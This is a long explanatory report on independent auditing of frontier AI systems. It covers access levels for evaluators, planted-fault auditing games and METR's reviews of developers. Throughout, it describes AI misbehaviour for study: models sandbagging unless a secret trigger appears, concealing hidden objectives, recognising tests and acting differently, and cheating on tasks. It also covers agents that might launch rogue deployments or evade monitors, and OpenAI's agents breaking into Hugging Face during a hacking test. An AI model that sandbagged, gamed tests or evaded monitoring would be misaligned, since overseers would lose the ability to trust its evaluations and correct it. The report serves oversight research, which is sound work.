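# Independent auditing of AI systems: access, incentives and the role of government examiners

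## What is an independent audit of an AI system, and who carries it out?

In an independent audit of an AI system, someone other than the company that built it checks whether the system and the company's handling of it match the company's claims or meet an outside standard. The auditor examines evidence, some of it not public, and reports a conclusion to people who won't see that evidence. Investors have long relied on audits of company accounts. Audits of the most capable AI models, such as those behind the chatbots and software agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are new, and people use the word "audit" loosely for them.

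### Audit, evaluation, red-teaming and inspection

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims by a qualified party. Its purpose is assurance, so that other people can trust that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the standards that apply. The paper is also advocacy. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for audits but does not intend to conduct any (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Several co-authors work for organisations that could carry out audits.

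An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It measures a model's capabilities or behaviour, such as how many chemistry questions it answers correctly or how often it deceives a user, but somebody still has to decide what the result means for safety. An outside organisation that runs such tests is an evaluator, whether or not it gives an audit conclusion.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail or do harm. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, calls this adversarial testing and describes structured attempts to get around a model's safeguards with techniques a malicious user might try. One successful attempt proves that a system has a weakness, but a week without success doesn't prove that it has none, since the next team may be more skilled or have more time.

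In an inspection, an official with public authority goes to the company's premises, opens its records and checks whether it keeps the rules. This official is called an examiner, a reviewer whom an authority appoints and who owes a duty to the public rather than to the developer. Banks have examiners, but the outsiders who review AI developers have so far mostly come at the developer's invitation.

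Reviews also differ by who does them. In a first-party review, the developer checks its own work. This includes reviews by an internal audit department, however independent it is of the product teams. A second-party review is done by someone with a stake in the product, usually a customer, such as a hospital that tests a chatbot before buying it. A third-party reviewer neither makes the product nor buys it. Some cases don't fit these categories well, such as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Each reviewer was an outsider, but as a competitor it had an interest in the results.

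Third-party reviews of AI systems serve different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum describes outsiders who confirm a developer's work by re-running its tests or checking its reasoning, those who investigate the same question with their own methods, and those who provide specialist skills when the in-house team is short of them. This last kind of help is useful, but nobody outside the company can rely on it as an audit. The definition in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) covers model evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to examine the whole company, and by that standard they found that auditing of the most advanced AI did not yet exist at the end of 2025. However, they counted the evaluator METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report as an early audit, at the lowest of their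 four grades of confidence.

### What there is to look at

The core of an AI system is the trained model, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights as the model processes huge amounts of text, and they determine how it responds to a question.

Some of the model's safeguards are tendencies that the developer has trained into it, such as refusing certain requests. Others are separate programs, called classifiers, that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Staff may also watch for suspicious accounts. A reviewer can check the training data for dangerous material, or for answers to a safety test, whose presence would spoil the test. Checkpoints are saved versions of the model from different points in its training, and a reviewer can compare several to find out when a behaviour first appeared. Logs record what the systems did.

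A reviewer also examines the company's decisions, including who approved a release, on what evidence, and who objected. This involves reading minutes, release checklists and message threads, and interviewing staff. Brundage and colleagues add computing hardware to the list of things to examine, because computing time that the company cannot explain may be a sign of a model that the company has not shown the auditor.

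An audit's findings depend on which of these the reviewer sees. Suppose a developer claims that "our safeguards stop the model from giving dangerous chemical help". This may be true of the public chatbot but not of a preview version that a business partner uses with looser filters. It may be true in March but not in April, after an engineer relaxes a threshold. Ten conversations from ten accounts may each look harmless but together provide a recipe. And if someone steals the weights, they can run the model without the filters, which are on the developer's servers. An auditor who tested only the public chatbot, in March, one conversation at a time, could write a report that was accurate but misleading. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and it is their main reason for auditing companies rather than single models.

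### The chemical claim, taken through an audit

An audit begins with the choice of a claim, and this one is too vague to test. It doesn't specify the model, the chemicals, or whether the safeguards must stop a curious teenager or a trained chemist with a month to spare. A testable version might be that, with the public product's filters on, a skilled tester who has forty hours cannot obtain a working route to any substance on an agreed list. OpenAI holds that the most useful evaluation reports specify the claim behind the test. But auditors rely on developers for these claims, and Brundage and colleagues complain that developers' statements about how well their safeguards work are often vague. If a company claims very little, an auditor has little to check. They propose measuring the company against outside standards too, but concede that nobody has yet agreed on a sufficiently detailed set.

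The reviewer and the developer then agree on a contract for access. To test this claim, the reviewer wants both the public product with all its safeguards and a version with the safeguards off. Without the second version, the reviewer can't easily tell whether attempts failed because the filters worked or because the model lacked the chemistry knowledge. The developer also decides how much time the reviewer gets. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release and cut down its plans to fit, but then got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

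The reviewer may then re-run some of the developer's own chemistry tests to see whether the results match, and probe further by asking whether those tests measure help with making a weapon or only textbook knowledge. Meanwhile, a red team tries to get past the filters. Unless the developer hands over the weights, all of this testing depends on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues list the problems this can cause: tight limits on the number of questions, updates to the model partway through a test, and a weaker version that the provider swaps in without notice when demand is high. Companies also often decline to promise that they will not train on the test questions, which makes the next round of results less informative.

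Even in a well-run test, the worst answer that testers obtain shows only that the system can behave at least that badly, and is little evidence of how much worse it could get. Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested and may change their behavior in response, which makes a good result even weaker evidence that the system is safe.

The developer normally comments on a draft before anything is published. This is reasonable, because the reviewer may have misread a setting or included a passage that amounts to instructions for an attacker. The second risk is serious in the chemical case, where the most convincing evidence of a failure is the recipe itself. But commenting on the draft also gives the company a chance to pressure the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let the developer respond only at defined points, with its objections on the record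 so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

Under their scheme, the report gives the scope, the level of confidence, the conclusion and the reasoning, with a shortened public version where the full one is too sensitive. An honest conclusion about the invented claim might be "In three weeks, with the public product and one unguarded version, we found no way to obtain a working route to the listed substances." This is a much weaker claim than "our safeguards stop the model". In practice, readers often get only a mention in the system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a new model, and sometimes the card does not name the evaluator. Whether the evaluator may publish separately depends on what it negotiated. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research describes its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its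 work at OpenAI as essential. This right is useful because readers who know what the evaluator could not see can discount its conclusion accordingly.

The audit's conclusion also goes out of date. If the developer replaces the chemical filter a week later, the report no longer describes the current product. Unless somebody is monitoring the system, the reviewer may learn of the change late or not at all.

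Last, someone has to act on the findings. The developer can fix the filter, delay the release or do nothing. A customer can decide not to use the system, an insurer can refuse cover, and a regulator can intervene where a law gives it the power. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before a release that the developers then addressed. But the reviewer cannot fix the filter. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", says Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

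### Who the reviewers are

The head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes legislation on outside verification, told NPR that the field consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide. These organisations and the other reviewers fall into roughly five types.

- Non-profit evaluators include METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and which Brundage and colleagues listed as a non-profit in January 2026; and Transluce, which studies how models behave and how well developers' own tests capture it.
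- Commercial firms include Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which tests hacking skills, Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, and the consulting firm Accenture, which has agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic.
- Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release.
- The EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and comes closest on this list to an examiner.
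- Unappointed researchers, such as academics, security specialists and civil-society groups, mostly test what any customer can use, and no developer chose them.

Some auditors don't fit neatly into one type. Staff at the British and American institutes serve the public, as an examiner does, but their tests before release have depended on developers' cooperation. Accenture is an outsider at Anthropic but also a business partner. NPR found that it has a separate arrangement to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools, and the two firms did not address the overlap in their press releases about the evaluators.

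### From voluntary tests to promises and laws

Until recently, nearly all independent auditing depended on the goodwill of AI companies. In 2024 OpenAI offered the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, early access to its next model, as The Decoder reported. A year later it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the candidates for launch. But outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Companies "kind of write their own rules", Brundage told Kahn in January 2026. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work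 inside their companies with the kind of access employees have, and more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such reviewers independent. That same month, six companies signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. California's governor signed one law on standards for verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators, and nearly 30 countries backed a call for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Several safety researchers said the terms fell well short of the September promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI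 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In Congress, a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act would require the leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

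## What can a reviewer learn from each kind of access?

A developer starts every review knowing much more than the reviewer does. Its engineers picked the training data and know what they filtered out and what probably got through. They have the results of tests on earlier versions, including results the company never published. The company also has logs of past incidents. Its staff may have worked with the new model for months before any outsider saw it, and some may have doubts they never put in writing.

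In an older example, from around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking News Feed posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) recounts that Facebook's own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider could have found many angry posts by scrolling through the feed, but could not have seen the weighting that raised their ranking.

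Besides withholding facts, a developer can retrain the model after the test or loosen a filter without the reviewer's knowledge. Casper, Kolt and colleagues warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Such changes needn't be dishonest. Developers often keep working on a model until its release, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that a model may change so much during a 20-day review that the reviewer's version is too different from the released one.

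A reviewer can uncover a hidden fact months later by reading an old test report or talking to the engineer who wrote it. But to detect an unseen action, the reviewer has to be there when it happens or find a record that the developer couldn't edit.

### Queries only

With black-box access, a reviewer can send the model any input and read its output, much as an ordinary ChatGPT user does. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this much access. They compare four things a developer could open to an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the design of the model before training, and the trained model itself. Of these, only the trained model fully determines how the system behaves. Two models with the same training data can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, because the result also depends on the learning method, the settings and many other factors. With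 black-box access, the reviewer gets answers from the specific system under review.

Queries also expose few trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse the same test on different models, even after a developer changes the internal design. An auditor can also test situations that haven't come up yet. For example, New York City's law on hiring software, which Cen and Alur use as a case study, requires a yearly bias audit. The city's rules tell auditors to rely on historical data from real use of the software unless there is too little of it. They also forbid auditors to infer a missing race or sex, so applicants who didn't state theirs drop out of the analysis. An auditor who can query the software can fill such gaps with invented applications.

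The main weakness of queries is that nobody can send enough of them to reliably find rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 100,000. A tester who sends 10,000 random questions has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it, while a product that handles ten million questions a day would produce about a hundred such answers daily. Testers improve their odds by targeting likely weak spots, but their results then depend on where they thought to look. Casper and colleagues report that query-based methods have been unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour.

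A reviewer who can only query the public product can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from its filters. Asking the chatbot why it refused doesn't help much, because language models' explanations of their answers often don't match the process that produced them.

### Versions without safeguards, and raw reasoning

Developers can give a reviewer access without safeguards by supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and switching off the filters around it. The reviewer can then estimate how much the model could help someone who got past its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, since the reviewer only sends inputs and reads outputs.

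Reviewers still face the problem of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If a model fails a chemistry test even without its safeguards, it may lack the knowledge, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. It may also be performing below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users may see only a summary. A reviewer who can read the raw reasoning text can often tell whether the model tried and failed or decided not to help. The text may also contain dangerous reasoning that the final answer leaves out. But it may be an incomplete or inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer, so a clean transcript is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A worrying passage is still a good reason to investigate further.

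### Fine-tuning and the inside of the model

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a small set of new examples. Reviewers value this because a developer's safety training may suppress a harmful ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. A reviewer who can fine-tune can therefore look for suppressed abilities and judge the worst case more reliably. This is especially relevant if customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

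Fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones, so if the score goes up afterwards, the reviewer has to work out whether the model already had the ability. Fine-tuning also takes expertise, and developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings. A reviewer who gets a model without the developer's code may therefore waste much of the review on setup.

A more limited kind of access lets the reviewer see the model's probabilities. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, but the public product shows only the piece it selects. If a model had a 2% chance of starting a harmful answer, ten attempts would probably produce ten refusals, but a reviewer who could see the probabilities would spot the risk at once. Charnock and colleagues call both fine-tuning and this partial view "grey-box" access.

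With white-box access, the reviewer can work with the model's weights and activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. The reviewer can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. The search can find strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

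The reviewer can also look for evidence that a problem is absent, which is very hard to get from queries. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. With queries alone, the reviewer can pose as a conservative in some conversations and a liberal in others, then compare the answers. With access to the activations, the reviewer can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the user's politics from them. If no probe can do this, the model probably has no information on which to base the pandering. That would be stronger evidence than many harmless conversations, although a probe can also fail because the reviewer built it badly. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is still an unsolved problem.

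### Data, documents and staff

Even with complete access to a model, a reviewer can't see how the company made it. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to the surrounding information, such as training data, source code, internal test results and deployment details.

Training data can suggest what a model may have learned. A developer might disclose only which topics it excluded, or it might let reviewers search the data and see how much dangerous material got through the filters. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. However, reviewers can't establish from the data what the finished model will do because, as Cen and Alur note, many different models can come from the same data.

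Charnock and colleagues point out that internal test results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak, because the developer may report scores only with the safeguards on. Full transcripts of the tests let the reviewer check whether a low score reflects a real limit in the model's abilities or a poor test. A simpler substitute is an attestation, a short statement from the developer about what its own tests found. OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Readers have to take such a statement on trust, even though an audit is supposed to spare them from relying on the developer's word.

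Documents and logs can show why a company made a choice and what it did after learning of a fault. Cen and Alur argue that queries miss this information, and that it matters because American law often takes intent into account when assigning blame. Complete logs are also the best way to catch the unseen actions described earlier. Interviews can reveal doubts that nobody wrote down, if employees feel free to voice them. Testing is still necessary, because even a company with careful records and sincere staff can have a model that fails in a way nobody there has noticed.

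### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need both white-box and outside-the-box access. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from deeper access, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a system is free of faults. Developers have sometimes argued the opposite. Google, lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

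Cen and Alur agree that queries are not always sufficient, but worry that audits tailored to the internals of every system would be too expensive to repeat across an industry, and that broad access creates risks of its own. They suggest treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for instance that a hiring tool complies with the law, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. As in court, whoever wants to overturn the presumption carries the burden of proof. After setting the presumption and the acceptable error rate, the auditor can work out what evidence the test needs, and therefore how much access it requires beyond queries.

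A developer's incentive to give auditors access depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a model is safe, an auditor with too little access to prove otherwise has to let it pass, so the developer gains by limiting access. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, a lack of access counts against the developer.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

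| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries to checkpoints and to versions without safeguards; raw reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the reviewer's own data; probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to internal activity; freely designed fine-tuning; filters to test separately |
| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); topics in the training data; the safeguards and how well they perform; short statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods; settings and tool connections | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
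| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Major jumps in ability, when the release depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They based the levels on public information about past reviews and expect to revise them. The Code defines best practice partly by what model providers already accept, so if providers all offer little access, the minimum stays low.

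They also warn that one kind of access can't make up for the lack of another. A full description of the training data won't reveal a backdoor that a reviewer could find in the weights, and a reviewer with only four days can make little use of a thousand pages of documents.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a taskforce report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three access levels but defines them differently. Its table of access types places raw reasoning and system prompts at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. Two evaluators could therefore both report "AL1 access" although only one had read the model's reasoning. An audit report should list exactly what the reviewer had access to, as Casper and colleagues also recommend.

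### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can test the value of different kinds of access by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score the auditors, which nobody can do in a real review. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes one such "auditing game", in which researchers trained a model to pursue, and conceal, the aim of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. Three of four teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Skilled people can evidently find a planted aim, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often they would.

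*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, describes a harder game that tested whether auditors could spot models that hide their abilities. One team prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability on at least one test unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, although some had odd habits. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were hiding their abilities, without knowing how the models had been trained.

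In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but they couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, and they classified two correctly. Someone tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. The table gives the probability the auditors assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

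| Model | Was it hiding ability? | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors probably exaggerated some of these figures, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model, but their mistakes are still serious. After the first phase, they wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Yew, the model they trusted least, was a copy of their trusted comparison model, altered to look larger. They expected a model of that apparent size to be more capable and took its weakness as a sign of deceit. With reliable records of Yew's origin, they would have cleared it in minutes. The rules deliberately kept those records from them, but a developer's files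 would normally contain them.

Access to the models' internals gave better evidence than the auditors realised. Their deception probes gave strong readings on Cedar across many of the tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the auditors couldn't be sure the probes were measuring deception, and some harmless behaviour also triggered them, so the auditors relied mainly on transcripts and prompts, which misled them.

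Fine-tuning helped the auditors most. They trained a model on one correct worked example from a test, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed its underperformance. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the hacking test where Oak was underperforming, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. But some harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which kept the auditors suspicious of it.

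A reviewer with fine-tuning access can bring out a hidden ability without being able to prove that the model was hiding it. That is enough for many decisions. A developer choosing safeguards, for example, needs to know what the model can do, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a way to remove possible sandbagging. They caution that the study had only one team of auditors, that both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and that a model deliberately trained to underperform may be easier to unlock than one that came to do so for its own reasons.

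*AuditBench* compares tools on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four different ways. Some flattered every user, for example, and others subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

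With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the model's internals. In each, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them on the model under investigation and gave the agent the results. The best tool gave the model under investigation plain text to continue instead of chat messages. When the agent had to run the same techniques itself, it did no better than with chat, partly because it often didn't use them.

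Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity had mixed results. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained more strongly against confessing. In some cases the agent had the relevant evidence but didn't recognize its significance. For example, one tool showed that a model was processing the input and output formats of programming problems, which was closely related to its habit of writing code that only appeared to solve them. The agent still kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

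Some tools helped in individual cases. The agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks internal activity down into recognisable concepts. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 with a tool that wrote the opening words of the model's answers. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

These results weaken the claim that examining a model's internals is always the better method, at least with current tools. They don't show that an ordinary user's access is enough, because the successful techniques needed control over the exact text that goes into the model, which a public chat window doesn't offer. A developer could grant this control without sharing its weights. Most of the paper's authors were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and a developer might welcome the finding that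 outsiders can audit a model without its weights, but the authors released the models and code so that others can check the results.

The two experiments also measured different things. The agent in *AuditBench* knew that every model had a planted behaviour and was allowed nine wrong guesses, so its score doesn't reflect false alarms. Taylor and colleagues counted false alarms, and their auditors raised many. False alarms matter in a real review because the reviewer doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The *AuditBench* agent was also a fairly weak model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one, or an experienced person, might make better use of the internal tools. On this evidence, there is a stronger case for including fine-tuning in a serious review of dangerous abilities than for including internal tools, whose case depends more on how they may improve.

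### When the model can tell that it is being tested

In most audits, the thing under examination doesn't react to the auditor, and Cen and Alur rely on this in their case for queries. If an auditor asked a company's managers to assess invented job applications, the managers could hide their real preferences. Cen and Alur argue that an AI system, by contrast, is easy to query repeatedly and that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice.

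That guarantee no longer holds for the most capable models. Taylor and colleagues cite research which found that these models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. A model can have this evaluation awareness without planning to deceive anyone. It may have learned in training to behave most carefully when text resembles an exam, just as a driver, without much thought, slows down near a police car.

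A model's behaviour in tests may be unreliable evidence for a reviewer. Charnock and colleagues mention a concern that Apollo Research raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that deceived testers at a low rate. The low rate could have meant that the model was honest, or that it recognised the tests. A reviewer can't tell which explanation is right from the score alone, or by running more tests of the same kind.

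Deeper access can partly help a reviewer find out whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. If the model's raw reasoning mentions that the situation looks like a test, the reviewer knows to discount the result, but the absence of such a remark proves little. Fine-tuning can recover abilities that a model doesn't show in a test, as it did with Cedar, but it changes the model, so it can't show how the original would have behaved outside a test. The best evidence of that is a record of ordinary use. A reviewer with access to logs can compare the model's conduct in tests with its conduct on real work inside the company. If the two differ, the test results are suspect, whatever the cause. The reviewer needs the company's records as well as its model to make this comparison, so the developer has to trust the reviewer with sensitive material.

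### Theft, leaks and secure access

Developers object that giving each additional outsider access creates another way for secrets to leak. The weights of a leading model would be very valuable to a competitor or a hostile government, and nobody can take back a stolen copy. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, theft of the know-how needed to build a similar one, tampering, and accounts that stay open after a review has ended. Google supported their work, which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

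In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong argument against sending out copies of a model, but a much weaker one against letting reviewers study a model that stays on the developer's own servers.

Lesser kinds of access carry risks too. A skilled outsider can work out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Someone who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Even query access lets a competitor train its own model on the answers, which OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done. So a developer that restricts its reviewers to queries gives up a lot of scrutiny and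 is still exposed to copying.

Casper and colleagues describe a way for a reviewer to study a model in depth without getting a copy of it. The reviewer writes an analysis, possibly using a mock version of the model, and sends it to the developer's servers, which run it on the real weights and return only the results. They call this "de facto white-box" access, because the reviewer can do almost everything except copy the weights. The difficult part is deciding which results are safe to return, since a reviewer could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests, with a process for settling disputes so that security doesn't become an excuse for refusing an awkward test.

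Reviewers can also work on site at an AI developer, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of these inspectors, from about 80 countries. A developer could set up a secure room, screen the people who enter it and keep their personal devices off the company's wireless network. It could give them company machines and accounts that open only the files they need and expire automatically. On-site reviewers can work more flexibly than remote ones, but they need travel, office space and employees to supervise them.

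Isolated computing may eventually reduce the need for supervision. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a program on secret data without exposing the data. An evaluator could use one to run its private test questions on a developer's private model without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues consider such tools promising but not ready for reliable use at scale. The tools need to become more efficient on large computations, and current enclaves require everyone to be online at the same time.

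Contracts are the oldest safeguard against leaks. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under non-disclosure clauses backed by penalties, and AI developers already rely on similar agreements with their own staff. Casper and colleagues add that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. But penalties apply only after a leak has happened, which does little to help if the model's weights have leaked.

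All of these measures take staff time, and some developers may not have people with the right experience. Charnock and colleagues think these demands are manageable and that the leading companies could meet their middle level, AL2, today. The measures also have a drawback for the reviewer. Someone who works on the developer's machines, under accounts that record every file and command, shows the developer what the tests are and where they are heading. That record protects the weights, but it could also help a developer prepare the model for the next test. To prevent this, the two sides could agree that only the security staff may read the records during the review, and that the reviewer may run some tests without notice.

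## What have evaluators inside AI companies been allowed to see and publish?

METR took part in four reviews of AI developers between February and August 2026, two of them inside OpenAI's offices. It had a different combination of access and freedom to publish each time. METR has been unusually open about its terms, so these reviews are a useful baseline for judging what OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September and what OpenAI agreed to in November.

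### METR's reviews before the September promises

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR examined whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. It also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time, but could not have made them robust against serious efforts to find and stop them.

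METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report, although METR had to submit its reports for approval under some earlier arrangements. METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response.

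Other terms favoured the companies. A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its information, so one that disliked its private report could have left without readers learning that it had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

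METR chose to leave out certain unflattering claims that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it contested relatively few redactions. METR says its work depends on good relationships with developers and that this influenced its decisions. Because this pressure pushes only towards leniency, any bias in the report probably favours the companies, though most editors would also cut claims that were weak and beside the point. METR stands by its conclusions but concedes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

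METR later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with less access and less freedom. It worked remotely with the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that they would check only for confidential material. It also says the review didn't change its conclusions. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

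That legal right was important because METR had trouble with its own measurements. METR usually estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR didn't consider either figure reliable. It relied partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared with it to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

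In the Sol evaluation, METR saw too little of OpenAI's internal workings to judge the company's practices, yet OpenAI had more control over the text than it had over the Frontier Risk Report. The limits on publication evidently depended on negotiation as well as on how sensitive the material was.

The Sol evaluation also gave METR a reason to want to work inside AI companies. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring picked this up. But a later model that appears to misbehave less may only have learned to evade the monitors. METR says ordinary pre-release tests can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

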